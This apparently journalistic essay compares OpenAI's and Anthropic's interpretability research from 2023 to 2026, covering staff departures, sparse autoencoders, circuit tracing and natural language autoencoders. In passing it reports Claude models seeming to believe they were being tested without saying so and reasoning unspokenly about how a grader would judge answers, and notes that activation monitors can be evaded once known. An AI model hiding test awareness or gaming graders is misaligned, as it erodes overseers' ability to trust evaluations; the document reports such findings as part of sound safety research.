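The team's size isn't public. Mossing is the closest it has to a known leader, having managed the persona research and been listed last on the sparse-circuits paper, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. OpenAI doesn't appear to have named a successor. The March advert could have been meant to expand the team or to replace someone who had left.

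OpenAI's Alignment team also welcomed interpretability researchers when it advertised for someone to study how training affects whether a model's written reasoning stays readable. The job might also involve applying new monitoring methods to the company's largest training runs. An interpretability researcher who wanted to work on OpenAI's newest models would have had good reason to choose that job over studying how a small model handles quotation marks.

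Management above these teams changed again in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Josh Achiam, a co-author of Transformer Debugger who later led the Mission Alignment team, had resigned days earlier. Gizmodo quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying that the company now trains models "at a much faster cadence". That makes autoencoders less practical, since each one fits a single layer of a single model. The coverage doesn't mention the Interpretability team, so it is unclear whether its budget or its place in the company changed.

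### Anthropic over the same years

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it worked on the same problem without a breakup like OpenAI's. The table lists a main project for each year, with the number of authors in brackets.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons (10) | Sparse autoencoders on a very small model (25) |
| 2024 | 16 million latents on GPT-4 (9) | 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet (22) |
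| 2025 | Sparse models of Python code (6) | Circuit tracing in commercial models (27) |
| 2026 | Agreement with Goodfire | Natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 (20) |

Anthropic's author lists were already more than twice as long as OpenAI's before anyone left the Superalignment team, so the departures can't explain the whole difference. The counts are also crude, because companies differ in whom they credit and OpenAI's 2025 persona paper had a different but overlapping set of authors.

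In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that follows features from layer to layer inside a working product. The researchers replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then graph the strongest contributions. One published graph traces how a model names the opposite of "small" in Chinese and in French. The researchers also found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans a rhyme before writing the line. At the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, it already represents "rabbit" as a candidate for the last word of the next line.

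In their sparse-circuits paper, Gao and colleagues wrote that this approach doesn't fully explain why an attention head attends to one token instead of another, and that the connections it finds between features across prompts are so noisy that researchers have to analyse each prompt separately. OpenAI's circuits account for every connection, but only in models that complete simple Python. For safety, Anthropic's approach had the advantage of examining a model that people were using.

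Its 2026 method looks surprisingly like OpenAI's work from 2023. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a list of activations, *h*, in place of one token and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations as *ĥ*. Training rewards the verbalizer for a small error:

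reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

OpenAI scored its 2023 explanations in a similar way, by converting activations to text and back, but didn't train the explainer or the simulator on the score. Anthropic trains its versions of both models on the equivalent test, and describes the whole residual stream at a token instead of one neuron.

The two models are scored on how much of the variation in the activations can be recovered from the text. They preserved 30–40% after initial practice on summaries and 60–80% after full training. On the scale OpenAI used for autoencoders in 2024, 60–80% would be an error of 0.4 to 0.2, about the range its formula predicts for millions of latents on GPT-4. The result shows that a few paragraphs of text can carry a lot of what is in the activations, but it doesn't show which method is better, because the models and layers differ.

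Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually match the passage's theme but often contain invented details, such as a king's name when the passage mentions only the dynasty. To test whether a description reflects something the model uses, they took the one for the carrot poem, changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The steering worked about half the time, and the model sometimes wrote very odd lines.

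Anthropic used the method when it assessed Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The method also found cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested without saying so. The researchers can't check such a belief directly, but signs of it were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview revealed unspoken reasoning about how a grader would judge an answer.

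OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a release assessment that relies on a model's internals in this way. Its persona studies have the components needed for one, including a latent whose activation rises before bad behaviour is visible, but the researchers studied models they had deliberately made misaligned. The lack of such an assessment is the clearest gap between the two companies' published work, and it has little to do with the number of latents.

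### The case that the work became more applied

Both lines of research that OpenAI published in 2025 go back to the 2024 autoencoder project. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues described finding safety-related latents in GPT-2 small by writing a prompt, choosing a "positive" and a "negative" next token, and multiplying each latent's activation by its gradient. This was an early version of the December 2025 attribution method, which compares whole answers instead of single tokens. The 2024 paper also credits Gao with "some early explorations into circuit sparsity", the subject of the next paper Gao led.

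OpenAI's autoencoder research moved towards practical problems. In 2024 OpenAI mostly measured how good the latents were. A year later it was using autoencoders to diagnose why a model had gone wrong, and by the end of 2025 it was using them to compare two different faults. This shift followed the plan OpenAI had announced in June 2024.

The table of projects fits this account less well in two places. The sparse-model project was less applied than anything OpenAI had done since 2023, and it also had the most new authors. The autoencoder work also lagged behind OpenAI's model releases. OpenAI described GPT-4's latents about 15 months after releasing the model, and GPT-4o's after about 13, so the delay had not grown by 2025. But OpenAI has since released the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families without publishing a dictionary for either.

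### The case that it shrank after the departures

Five of the thirteen authors left within about six months in 2024, the published dictionary shrank to an eighth of its size, and a full year passed before the next major paper. The Superalignment team had complained about compute, so a loss of resources is plausible.

Thirteen months separated the 2023 and 2024 papers, with only the debugger released in between, so the later year without publications is weaker evidence of decline than it looks. OpenAI then published four pieces of interpretability research between June and December 2025, more than in any of the previous few years. A group crippled by the departures probably could not have done that, though each project may have used less compute than the GPT-4 autoencoder.

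Signs that the work shrank are stronger for 2026. Mossing left, Coxon probably did too, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a successor to either the persona studies or the sparse models. During the summer its leaders were trying to buy an interpretability company. OpenAI's *Research* page lists nine items from 21 October to 6 November, and none is mainly about interpretability, although one describes how the company monitors models for misalignment. That period is short, and the company's alignment blog, where the attribution study appeared, is separate. If the work did shrink in 2026, the resignations of May 2024 probably weren't the direct cause, because the team had its most productive year in between.

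### The case that researchers changed their minds about autoencoders

In the sparse-circuits paper, Gao and colleagues argue that autoencoder-based methods produce readable circuits by hiding complicated computations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the method as well as the model. Because Gao had led the 2024 autoencoder project, this criticism is stronger evidence than it would be from an outsider.

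Other laboratories were also moving away from large autoencoders. Google DeepMind made autoencoder research a lower priority in March 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues complain that autoencoder features have unpredictable gaps and that someone still has to work out what each one means. Anthropic lost none of its leaders in 2024, yet its main projects also moved from large dictionaries to other methods. If OpenAI's Superalignment team had survived, it might well have stopped building larger autoencoders anyway.

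OpenAI's researchers still used sparse autoencoders in June 2025, after most of the results critical of them had appeared, and again that December. The sparse-circuits paper suggests that making sparse models as wide as typical autoencoders, with millions of units, might produce cleaner concepts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, includes a new type of sparse autoencoder and calls the general method "a valuable tool". Gao was also interested in sparse circuits before most of the criticism appeared.

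Doubts about sparse autoencoders explain why OpenAI stopped at 16 million latents better than they explain its later work. Anthropic shared those doubts and replaced its large dictionaries with methods that it ran on commercial models. It used one of those methods to decide what to fix before a release. OpenAI's replacement runs only on small models built for study, a difference that the shared doubts can't explain.

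### Unpublished work and computing budgets

A company can do a lot of interpretability research without publishing it. Pachocki said in September 2026 that OpenAI was actively pursuing monitors that read a model's activations, but OpenAI has published little about them. Such a monitor is less useful once people know how to evade it, so OpenAI would have a reason to keep its best one private. It could also have trained a dictionary for GPT-5 with more than 16 million latents without disclosing it. If, as Kokotajlo claims, staff felt discouraged from publishing on risk, the public record would be less complete after 2024 than before.

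The team's computing budget is just as hard to determine. OpenAI hasn't published a total for interpretability in any year, and even estimating the compute used in the 2024 run requires a guess about GPT-4's width. Suppose the team used 1 unit of compute out of the company's 100 in 2024, and 2 out of 1,000 in 2026. Its compute would have doubled while its share fell from 1% to 0.2%, and an outsider reading the papers could interpret this as either growth or neglect. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the team's headcount and compute for each year, with the compute given both as an amount and as a share of the company's total.
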